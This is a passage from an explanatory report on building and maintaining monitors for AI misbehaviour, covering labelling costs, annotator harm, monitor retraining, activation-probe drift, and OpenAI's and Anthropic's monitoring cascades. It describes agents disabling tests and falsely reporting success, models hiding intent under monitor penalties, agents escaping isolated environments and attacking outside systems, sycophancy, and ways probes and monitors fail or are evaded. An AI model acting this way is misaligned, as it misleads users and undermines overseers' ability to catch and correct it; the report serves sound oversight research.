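The researchers drew their starting sets by random sampling. When a category was too rare for that, they sometimes searched for prompts similar to a chosen text. That gets active learning started, but it again favours the kinds of case somebody already thought to look for.

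### What active learning has saved

OpenAI measured the effect of active learning on rare content in 2022, before reasoning monitors existed. Markov and colleagues began with 6,000 labelled texts from public sources. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and added about 2,000 newly labelled texts to the training data. They ran the experiment once with random selection and once with active learning, which combined a random sample, texts that scored above a threshold, and texts that scored near 0.5.

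The times in this table apply the 3 minutes a label assumed above to the shares that the researchers found.

| Content | Share, random | Share, active learning | Time per example, random | Time per example, active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything undesired | 3.4% | About 40% | 1.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 56 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 167 hours | 7.5 hours |

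The figures for the rarest content are rough. If they cover all three rounds, 0.03% of some 6,000 random texts is only about two. The overall pattern is still clear, because the classifier trained with active learning improved more in every category. The researchers reported a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories. They did not test diversity sampling by clustering because they lacked the computing power.

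For self-harm and extremely graphic violence, they found almost no public examples to start from, so they had GPT-3 write some from templates that specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and when the events happened. This helped at first, but the classifier got worse when they later added generated texts amounting to twice their labelled dataset, with labels taken from the prompts. They suspect the errors in those labels outweighed the benefit once they had plenty of good data.

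Active learning has also reduced labelling on other tasks. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) reports that recognising safety violations on building sites and in warehouses took 65–73% fewer labels with active learning than with full training, or about 1,100–1,400 labels per setting instead of about 4,000. In *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025), a toxic-comment classifier began with 50 labels and added five a round. Its improvement levelled off after 19 rounds, at 145 labels. A GPT model supplied all of them, so the experiment doesn't show what human labelling would have cost.

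Google Research (2025) claimed a far larger saving, a 10,000-fold reduction in training data, in the title of a report that August. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025) summarises the method in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model first labels a large pool of data, using a prompt with few or no examples. The team then clusters the results and looks for overlap between examples labelled positive and those labelled negative. Experts label only these confusing examples, and the team fine-tunes the model on their labels. The cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, stops rising.

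In the experiments, 250–450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, training on the expert labels gave 55–65% higher agreement with the experts than training on the crowd labels. This gain is relative, so the agreement may still not have been good. For example, a rise in kappa from 0.30 to 0.48 would be a 60% gain, and 0.48 is about the kappa that Ana and Ben reached. The 10,000-fold figure is the largest reduction in production systems, but the experiments cut the number of labels by a factor of roughly 220 to 400.

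Google's comparison changed both who did the labelling and which examples they labelled, so it can't show how much each change contributed. This may not matter much for a budget. Because 450 expert labels replaced 100,000 crowd labels, the switch saves money as long as an expert label costs less than about 220 times as much as a crowd label.

Teams can also use selection to build evaluations. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find data worth including in tests of a model's safety. Using both makes sense on cost grounds, because a logistic classifier can score millions of conversations for almost nothing and a reasoning model can then read the few that look promising. Data chosen this way can reveal that a fault exists, but a team can use it to estimate how common the fault is only if it also knows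 how likely each conversation was to be chosen.

### Letting a model do the labelling

A language model can replace the annotator as well as the filter. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the model can read a 10,000-token transcript for one cent. An annotator paid $30 an hour who spends half an hour on it costs $15, or 1,500 times as much. If the model's reasoning raised its cost tenfold, the annotator would still cost 150 times as much.

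Several recent projects have compared models' labels with people's. *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that read images as well as text, compared GPT-4o with majority votes from 35 annotators. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gave a small model, GPT-5-Nano, a written policy and checked its verdicts against the human labels in two public datasets. For *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), two graduate students scored 400 answers from AI agents without knowing which model or experimental condition produced each one.

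| Comparison | Model | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MME-Safety*, severity of harm | GPT-4o | 93.9% | 0.90 |
| *MME-Safety*, average for labels on answers | GPT-4o | 92.4% | 0.79 |
| *Regime-Conditional Verification*, PKU-SafeRLHF data | GPT-5-Nano | 91.9% | 0.84 |
| *Regime-Conditional Verification*, WildGuardMix data | GPT-5-Nano | 93.0% | 0.77 |
| *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, agents' answers | GPT-4o | – | 0.74 |

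GPT-5-Nano has higher raw agreement on WildGuardMix than on PKU-SafeRLHF but a lower kappa, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Calculated from the raw agreement and kappa, chance agreement is about 70% on WildGuardMix and 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

These results are good by the standard of human labelling. The two graduate students had a kappa of 0.79 with each other, only slightly above the 0.74 between GPT-4o and the main student. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.89 on about 800 answers. The samples differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit with the two models sharing habits of judgement that people don't have, which would make a second model a poor check on the first.

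Raw agreement above 90% is also less useful than it sounds when misbehaviour is rare. A model might recognise 90% of the 200 misleading transcripts among the 4,000 filtered ones and wrongly mark 5% of the rest as misleading. Nearly 95% of its labels would be right, but it would have marked 180 misleading transcripts and 190 harmless ones. More than half of the examples of misleading agents used to train the monitor would then be wrong.

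People can correct this at little cost by reading only the transcripts that the model marked. Reading those 370 takes 18.5 hours, compared with 200 hours for the full set, and the labour cost falls from $30 to about $3 per example found. The company loses the 20 cases that the model failed to mark. To find out what kinds of cases those were, it has to check a random sample of the unmarked transcripts, and it needs many more labels if it wants a firm limit on how many were missed.

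Fixed rules can do some labelling without a model. *SafetyDrift* (2026) studied how agents move towards unsafe actions over a run, which required a label for each of 2,947 steps. Rules based on the tool used and the sensitivity of the files labelled 85% of the steps, and Claude Haiku labelled the rest. The researchers then reviewed a sample. The rules could detect that an agent had sent an email, but not whether it had first removed the confidential parts.

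Models can also revise existing labels. In *Protect* (2025), which describes safety filters for companies, a "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from unsafe to safe. *Protect* presents these changes as corrections. Many probably are, since annotators make mistakes, but a model that is too lenient would also change mostly unsafe labels to safe. A team that relabels this way should have people review a sample of the changes without telling them which label came from the model.

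A model is also worth testing on the particular judgement before it labels the whole dataset. *AgentAuditor* (2025) had experts sort all 4,527 of its records of agents' behaviour into safety problems and security problems, because language models did badly at this in trials. *Lost in Localization* (2025) describes a small trial for labelling harmful text in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Six experts fluent in Singlish each labelled the same 50 examples, and the researchers tested six models on them. They then estimated how likely each model was to match the rest of the panel as well as a randomly chosen expert would. At 3 minutes a label, the trial would take the six experts 15 hours in total.

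### When specialists are worth their price

Specialists cost more per hour than ordinary annotators, and they often need training in the labelling guide too. They are most worth paying for when ordinary annotators can't see the fault. Someone who has never written code may not realise that a one-line change to a configuration file has switched off half the tests, and extra readings by similar people won't reveal it.

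There is little direct evidence on training specialists to label misbehaviour by AI agents, but a video-captioning project offers a comparison. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, wanted 200–400-word captions that described camera work accurately. Untrained annotators confused a camera moving forward with a lens zooming in. Over a year, the researchers worked with more than 100 professionals from film, game design and related fields to define about 200 terms, with decision rules and training materials for each.

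Writing a full caption could take more than ten minutes, even for a five-second clip. So the researchers asked trained experts to start by labelling details that are easy to miss, such as camera shake. A model drafted a caption from those labels, the experts wrote a critique of its mistakes, and the model revised the draft. In a user study, this was more accurate and efficient than having annotators edit captions by hand. The study compared ways of working, so it doesn't show how much the experts' training contributed. Models trained on better critiques also performed better.

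The result may carry over only in part. An annotator deciding whether a summary misled its reader has less to check against than one deciding whether a camera zooms, and a model's suggestions can bias that decision. Training does not always improve labels either, since 100 labelled examples gave the Brown University students no measurable help. The students had no decision rules to use with the examples, because nobody knew any that worked.

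Most of the cost of specialists is fixed (*F* in the cost formula). A $50,000 training programme adds $12.50 to each of 4,000 labels but only 50 cents to each of 100,000. Training specialists therefore suits a definition that will stay the same for a long time. If the company expects to change its definition every few months, its specialists are more useful on a small number of disputed cases. In the tutoring study, two experts used such cases to improve the instructions for everyone else, which took them about three hours each.

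### Harm to annotators

Training some monitors requires people to read material that can hurt them, whereas reading about disabled tests is at worst dull. The categories in the 2022 moderation system included sexual content involving minors, extremely graphic violence and support for self-harm, and people had to read examples of each to label them.

Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine in January 2023 on workers in Kenya who had labelled text of this kind for OpenAI. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour to be paid to their employer, Sama. All four workers he interviewed said that the work had scarred them mentally, and that counselling was hard to get and didn't help. Four interviews are too few to establish how common such harm is, but moderators in the United States made a similar complaint in a lawsuit against Facebook,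 saying that their work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle the lawsuit.

Active learning makes annotators encounter disturbing texts more often. At 20 texts an hour, an annotator reading OpenAI's random samples would have seen an undesired text about once every hour and a half. With active learning, it would have been about eight an hour. Annotators must still read the same number of disturbing texts to find 200 examples, but with far fewer harmless ones in between.

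A team can reduce the total by having a model label the clearest cases and sending people only the uncertain ones, or by showing people a short passage when that is enough to judge. It can also limit the hours each person spends on such material. Halving those hours while paying for the full day would double the cost of labour, from $30 to $60 per example in the company's filtered sample. Random sampling would have cost $15,000.

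## How is a monitor corrected after deployment?

Even a monitor trained on carefully collected labels will make mistakes after deployment that nobody saw in testing. Reviewers find some of them every day when they check its flags, and they will keep wasting time on the same kinds of mistakes until someone corrects the monitor.

### From a wrong flag to a new version

Suppose the monitor flags a run in which the coding agent switched off two tests and then reported that all the tests pass. The reviewer finds that the user had asked the agent to switch them off because they checked a feature that no longer exists, so she marks the flag as wrong. The team then has to work out why the monitor made the mistake, because the repair depends on the cause.

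An error may come from an unclear rule. For example, the labelling guide may not cover a report that is literally false but that the user will understand correctly. The team then has to amend the guide and relabel any training transcripts that the change affects. The monitor may also lack context. If the user made the request in a support ticket that the monitor never receives, the run looks exactly like real misbehaviour, and the team needs to give the monitor the ticket. If the request was in the transcript and the guide was clear, the problem is in the monitor itself, which needs more examples or, if it's a reasoning monitor, a clearer policy.

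A second reviewer can help show whether the monitor lacked context or the rule is unclear. The team first shows him only what the monitor saw. If he also flags the run, the monitor probably lacked context. If both reviewers see everything and still disagree, the rule is probably unclear.

A wrong diagnosis can make the monitor worse. If the team labels the run "harmless" and trains on it without adding the ticket, the training data shows an agent switching off tests and reporting success, but not why that was acceptable. After enough examples like this, the monitor will start to miss real cases.

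One corrected transcript has almost no effect on a monitor trained on thousands, so the team looks for similar ones. It might find 80 runs in which a user asked the agent to switch off a test, have annotators label them, train the monitor on 50 and hold out 30 to evaluate it. Active learning can help choose the runs. Some should be runs in which the user gave permission to switch off one test and the agent switched off three. Without those, the monitor may learn that any mention of permission makes a run harmless. For a reasoning monitor, adding one sentence to the policy may be enough, and the team can use all 80 runs to check that it works.

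### Comparing the two versions

Before release, the team runs the old and new versions on the same fixed test set, so that any difference in results comes from the monitors, not the transcripts. Retraining can shift all the scores, so the team sets a new threshold on the validation set that gives the same false-positive rate as before. If the guide has changed, the team also relabels the affected test transcripts. Otherwise, the test would count outputs that correctly follow the new rule as errors.

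Suppose the test set has 300 misleading transcripts:

| | New version flags | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 228 | 12 | 240 |
| Old version misses | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| Total | 249 | 51 | 300 |

Recall has risen from 80% to 83%, but this could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 12 would still occur about 16% of the time.

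Someone should read all 12 transcripts that only the old version caught, because they matter more than the totals. If in, say, nine of them the user mentioned the tests but never asked the agent to switch any off, the update has trained the monitor to miss a kind of misbehaviour that it used to catch. The team should then add contrasting examples and retrain before releasing the update. The case for release is much stronger if the 12 have nothing in common and the new version handles the 30 reserved runs well.

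The last check is to run the new version on live traffic without acting on its flags, as Anthropic did with its cascade. People then read a sample of the transcripts where the old and new versions disagree. This can reveal problems that appeared after a fixed test set was built.

### Searching for missed cases

If reviewers check only the cases a monitor flags, their corrections can only teach it to flag less, because they never see what it missed. To correct misses, the team has to find them another way, such as by paying people to look for them.

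Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this before reasoning monitors existed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise injuries in fiction. The classifier took three sentences of a story and a fourth written by a language model, and scored whether anyone was injured in the fourth. If the score was above the threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The researchers used injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe that an AI system must never cause, partly because people can recognise it without special training.

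The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets. Over three rounds, they added snippets aimed at the classifier's mistakes: 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3, and 4,904 that contractors made with a rewriting tool. Each time, they removed as many of the original snippets as they added, so a larger training set can't explain any improvement. They tested all four versions on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

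| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original snippets | 2 | 25.5% |
| With handwritten examples | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases too | 2 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted examples too | 2 | 24.5% |

The retraining made no visible difference on this test. The first version already missed so few injuries that a difference would have been hard to detect, since a classifier that misses two in one sample could easily miss none or four in the next. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long contractors took to find a new mistake. Between the first version and the last, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67.

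The low miss rate depended on a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. That works for a story generator because it can write another sentence. At the same rate, the company with 200,000 agent transcripts a day would get about 50,000 false flags a day.

Later that year the project's lead researcher, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the first announcement had been too positive. The retraining had not reduced the rate of random failures, and serious failures remained. In about 40 minutes, a colleague wrote a blatant description of a violent death that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The classifier had also failed to learn the examples properly. At a threshold of 50%, it passed more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted snippets, although most of them contained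 injuries.

Ziegler suspected that much of the classifier's apparent gain in robustness came from recognising signs of the contractors' examples. The contractors often repeated a successful tactic, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the final set. He recommended retraining after many small batches, so that contractors would have to keep finding new kinds of failure. He also thought the team should have rewarded them for finding the most serious failures, because most of their examples were borderline. Both suggestions would suit a team correcting a monitor, though the project didn't test either.

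In the discussion under the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 classified the violent death correctly when he told it to reason step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the example came from an attack on a different model, Redwood's own classifier. He said the important test was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model itself. Pope answered that GPT-3 got the example wrong when it didn't reason first, so reasoning seemed to help. Both points are fair, but Thomas's matters more for comparing versions of a monitor. When people collect cases because a monitor missed them, almost any replacement will look better on those cases. The team should keep them to check that old mistakes don't return, and compare versions on transcripts that it chose without looking at either monitor's verdict.

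### User reactions as feedback

Users also reveal mistakes, usually without meaning to. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls an AI judge, checks each conversation for anything ChatGPT did that might explain the change and quotes the evidence. Models then group similar problems. The method uses only conversations that users' settings allow OpenAI to use for improving its models.

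Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan gives no underlying rates, but if 1% of other conversations and 2% of these contained a violation, ChatGPT would have broken no rule in 98 of every 100 of them. The user may have received bad news, or wanted something that ChatGPT was right to refuse. A worsening mood can therefore help a team choose which conversations to read, but it is a poor label for violations, and someone still has to decide what went wrong.

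Some of the problems resemble this report's examples. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to do work in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't do such work, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight consecutive messages with much the same offer to continue, though any one of those offers would have been harmless. A third user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and the macro deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so a monitor might have found little wrong with the conversation before the user's complaint, which supplied evidence missing from the rest of the transcript.

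The method can also find a problem for the wrong reason. One user wanted help with a message asking somebody for a gift card, a possible romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because it wrongly attributed the distress in the draft message to the user. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

The judges also rate each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe). OpenAI compared their ratings with labels from human experts, using a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' severity ratings, followed by the older reasoning models o3 and o1. It also had the highest F1 for finding problems. More reasoning time helped too, but less than the choice of model. Problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so the judges' precision in normal use would probably be lower.

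A team correcting a monitor can best use these conversations as candidates for labelling. If an annotator confirms a violation that the monitor missed, the team has a new training example. If the annotator sees that something went wrong but the guide doesn't cover it, the guide needs a new rule. Sheahan suggests that starting from the effect on users could also reveal gaps in the Model Spec.

### Faults that please users

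A user who believes a false report has no reason to complain about it. The customer with the invoicing program may thank the agent and discover the disabled tests three weeks later, or never. The woman planning her walking holiday may not complain either if she enjoyed the conversation that kept her up.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, found evidence of this in real feedback. The researchers used a model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. They were studying conversations that could "disempower" users, for example by encouraging false beliefs or making personal decisions for them. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users showed signs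 of having adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or sent messages it wrote and there were signs that this went against their own values. Users often expressed regret in those conversations. Ratings therefore seem to reflect this kind of harm mainly when the user has noticed it.

Sharma and colleagues' evidence is limited because users choose whether to rate a conversation, and because the study could not show how the same users would have rated a better answer. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, addressed the second problem by randomly assigning participants to versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. One version was told to put accuracy first, and another to put agreement with the user above accuracy. In a separate benchmark test, where a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the first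 was 81.9% accurate and the second 8.7%. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They were discussing political opinions or getting advice on emails, so they had few chances to catch a factual mistake. People checking code might value accuracy more, but only where they could see the mistakes.

Some harm may never appear in the transcript. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments in which 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic assistant (one that flatters and agrees) over a neutral or a challenging one. Participants assigned to the sycophantic assistant reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. A monitor reading their chats could not detect this.

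A team that collected missed cases only from unhappy users would train its monitor to find misbehaviour that annoys people. The team can reduce this bias by also sampling conversations in which the user's mood improved or stayed the same, and by hiding the user's rating from annotators. When a fault is discovered later, as with the disabled tests, the company can trace the bug report back to the original run and label that transcript.

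### When the monitored model changes

A monitor can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. Activation probes are especially prone to this because their inputs, the monitored model's activations, change when the developer retrains that model. This is a practical problem, since Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now used in public versions of Gemini.

A linear probe measures how far the activations point in a fixed direction, *w*, so it can miss misbehaviour if retraining changes the direction that represents it. If misbehaviour gives a signal *w*·*h* of 8 and *b* is −4, as in the earlier pooling example, the score is 0.982. If retraining then rotates the part of the activations that represents misbehaviour by 60 degrees away from *w*, the signal falls to 8 × cos 60° = 4 and the score to 0.5. After a rotation of 90 degrees, the signal is 0 and the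 score is 0.018, the same as for a harmless transcript, even though the model still represents the misbehaviour just as strongly.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. He trained linear probes on two small open models, changed the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the same held-out prompts before and after each change. The changes included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run, and fine-tuning with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Below, a "large drop" means the AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and "unusable" means it ended below 0.70.

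| Change to the monitored model | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families of methods | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

The results also depended on what the probe detected. Probes for private information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC can also hide much of the damage. For probes that detected high-stakes requests, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which matters more for a monitor in use, fell by about 12 percentage points.

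Most of the lost performance can be recovered. When Duan trained new probes on the changed models, they typically recovered 98% of it. He also tested a repair that needs no new labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, learned a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This met his standard for repair in all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, requiring only that the repair recover half of the lost AUROC or raise AUROC above 0.70, but the best results were close to the original performance. A team still needs labelled test transcripts to check whether the repair worked.

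Moving a probe to a different model is harder, because the two models' activations may differ in length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) got around this by describing each text by its angular distance from several hundred fixed reference texts, measured within each model. A probe trained on those distances in one model can then be used in another. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their performance above chance. For predicting the right answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so only about 58% of the performance above chance remained. A transfer could also fail even when the new model contained the relevant information. Transferred probes could give a team some protection when a new model launches, while the team collects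 labels for a proper test.

Monitors that read text also need rechecking when the model they watch is replaced, because the new model may write differently. In its December 2025 work on monitorability, OpenAI raised the concern that reading a model's chain of thought may become less useful with changes in training methods and data, and with further scaling. A company that replaces its coding agent should therefore test the monitor on the new agent's transcripts, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

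### Why corrections stay out of the monitored model's training

Every confirmed flag is also an example of the monitored model misbehaving, so a developer may want to use the monitor's score as a penalty when training that model. In OpenAI's coding experiment of March 2025, penalising the reasoning that the monitor flagged left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent.

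A penalty based on the monitor's score falls if the model stops misbehaving, but also if it misbehaves in ways that the monitor doesn't flag. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs show misbehaviour before training and the monitor flags 80 of them. After training, it flags 4. This could mean that only 5 runs now show misbehaviour and the monitor's recall is still 80%, or that all 100 still do and its recall has fallen to 4%. The developer can't tell which has happened without some other way of finding the misbehaviour. Correcting the monitor avoids this problem because it doesn't change the monitored model.

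OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown the chain of thought to the models that graded transcripts in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, so the scores may have rewarded or penalised it. The company published evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but accidental exposure is a weaker test than deliberately penalising everything a monitor flags.

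Probes that developers keep updating may be an exception. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training a model against a frozen probe with training it against a probe that the researchers refit as the model changed. The model's activations shifted until the frozen probe no longer recognised harmful answers. The updated probes followed the shift, rotating by up to about 90 degrees. In one example, a model trained against an updated probe answered a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe, so its behaviour had changed as well as its activations. But refitting a probe requires correct labels for the model's latest answers. Developers can get these for harmful requests because the harm is visible in the answer. If an agent successfully misleads people, they may mislabel the deception that the probe is meant to detect.

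The company still needs to stop its agents from switching off tests. It can do that without using the monitor's score, for example by finding the training tasks that rewarded switching off a test and changing how they're graded. The monitor can then provide independent evidence of whether the change worked. Even using the monitor only to choose between finished models makes its evidence somewhat less reliable, because a company that trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest flags may have picked the one its monitor is worst at monitoring. A second monitor that the company doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions would help to check for that.

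## How do AI companies combine monitors with human reviewers?

Reviewers can only correct a monitor on the cases that reach them, and at a large AI company very few do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they monitor internal use of their own models. Models do most of the reading, and people decide what to do about the remaining cases.

### One monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed a GPT-5.4 Thinking monitor that read everything its internal coding agents had seen and done. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom or local setups. More serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a faster system could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

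By then the monitor had been running for five months and had processed tens of millions of agent runs. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level and went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. Many of these were tests by OpenAI staff, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the agents misbehaved.

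It does give a rough idea of the human workload. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor read about 200,000 runs a day, as many as at the invented company with the misleading coding agent. That company's reviewers could read 100 flags a day, but OpenAI's received only about seven. At half an hour each, those would take about three and a half hours a day to review. At the same speed, one person would need more than 8,000 working years to read all 30 million runs.

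Seven alerts a day is reassuring only if the monitor misses few cases. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others that they hadn't. This is weak evidence that it misses few cases, because employees report only what they notice.

When a company uses its latest model to monitor agents built on the same model, the monitor might share the agents' blind spots, or notice misbehavior and not report it. OpenAI acknowledged this concern and said it read each run several times with different monitors, including some based on older models.

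### Four layers before a person

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that OpenAI admitted its misalignment monitors weren't running on those evaluations. Improving the monitors would therefore have made no difference.

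OpenAI described a much larger system on 29 October. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at the time, the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the models use tools. It also monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and most work by other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

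| Layer | What does the checking | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The monitored model's activations |
| 1 | A reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use |
| 2 | Investigating agents | The agent's full history, and the results of code they run in an isolated environment |
| 3 | Further automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, other system records and past incidents |
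| Human response | Security and training staff | The evidence collected so far, and the affected systems |

OpenAI tuned the probes for high recall, which the first stage of a cascade needs, and accepts the extra false alarms. It is still evaluating whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes didn't flag.

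If the probes flag 2% of traffic, this sample adds another 4.9%, which more than triples the amount the reviewing model has to read. The sample does little for overall recall. If the probes catch 90% of misbehaving runs, it raises the share that reaches the reviewing model only to 90.5%. It is more useful for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour, provided the reviewing model recognises them. If the probes can't detect a particular fault at all, there is about an even chance that at least one of its first 14 occurrences reaches the reviewing model, and an 87% chance that at least one of the first 40 does.

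Traffic from internal use of Codex and from reinforcement learning runs for frontier models skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. It doesn't elaborate, but the probes may flag so much of this traffic that using them as a filter would save little computation. The reviewing model checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checking it at least every 30 minutes.

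Layer 2 has two kinds of investigator. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as unauthorised access to a system. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

The invoicing agent shows why both are useful. Suppose it was working inside OpenAI when it switched off two failing tests and reported that all the tests passed. The reviewing model might detect the contradiction at the end of the turn. An investigator could then switch the tests back on and run them to find out whether the code passes, which someone reading the transcript could only guess. The security investigator would probably find no reason to alert anyone, because the agent had permission to edit the tests. The alignment investigator could still report the case, and comparing reports might show that agents were doing the same thing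 in hundreds of other runs.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research tested the version in use before this expansion. They found gaps that could have left some agent activity unreviewed. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the gaps.

### When an alert should wake someone

High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep the company from paging people around the clock for everything. Only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts about most other traffic page people only during working hours. Paging is off for internal Codex use, even though these coding agents get some of the closest automated monitoring in the company.

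If 200,000 coding runs finish each day, a third of them at night, the monitor would need a false-positive rate below about one in 470,000 to wake someone by mistake at most once a week. Paging someone for every moderate-level alert in March would have meant about two pages a night.

Paging also costs money when there are no alerts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

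OpenAI's monitors and human reviewers have responded quickly in one real incident. During a training run in September, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened containment. A replay of the July attack also produced an early alert, but OpenAI ran that test itself and already knew what had happened.

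Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically. Otherwise, an agent may currently be able to carry on if the reviewer is asleep or busy with another case. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm at night could then halt an expensive training run until someone looks at it.

People reviewing these alerts depend heavily on what the investigators give them. In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, people relied too much on a model when they saw its verdict and explanation, and did better when they saw only quoted evidence. An on-call engineer with a few minutes to decide could easily make the same mistake. Putting the relevant log entries and tool calls before the investigator's conclusion would probably help.

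OpenAI handles outside customers differently. It monitors tool use by models that exceed its critical threshold for cybersecurity, but covers only some kinds of API request. The system can pause a conversation and ask the user to review what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The system doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers, so customers do much of the human review and OpenAI probably learns less about which alerts were right.

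### Anthropic's monitoring after the fact

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes measures that can block an action from asynchronous monitoring, which checks what an agent did without making it wait for approval. Anthropic does this with automated monitors for internal use, and also monitors training and evaluations. Its blocking measures include isolated environments, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes.

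How much protection asynchronous monitoring gives depends on three things:

chance of preventing lasting harm = *s* × *r* × *q*

The share of harmful actions for which a company prevents lasting harm is *s* × *r* × *q*, where *s* is the share of activity that the monitor reads, *r* is its recall, and *q* is the chance that someone acts on a flag while the damage can still be undone. Suppose a monitor reads everything and catches 80% of harmful actions, and reviewers get to its flags two days later. If half of the caught actions can still be reversed by then, the company prevents lasting harm in 40% of cases. If the monitor reads only a random half of the activity, this falls to 20%.

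A two-day wait for human review might be acceptable for the disabled tests, since the customer would otherwise discover them three weeks later. If the agent had published the customer's bank details, a review after two days would be too late to help. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is sensible because a late review can do little about an irreversible one.

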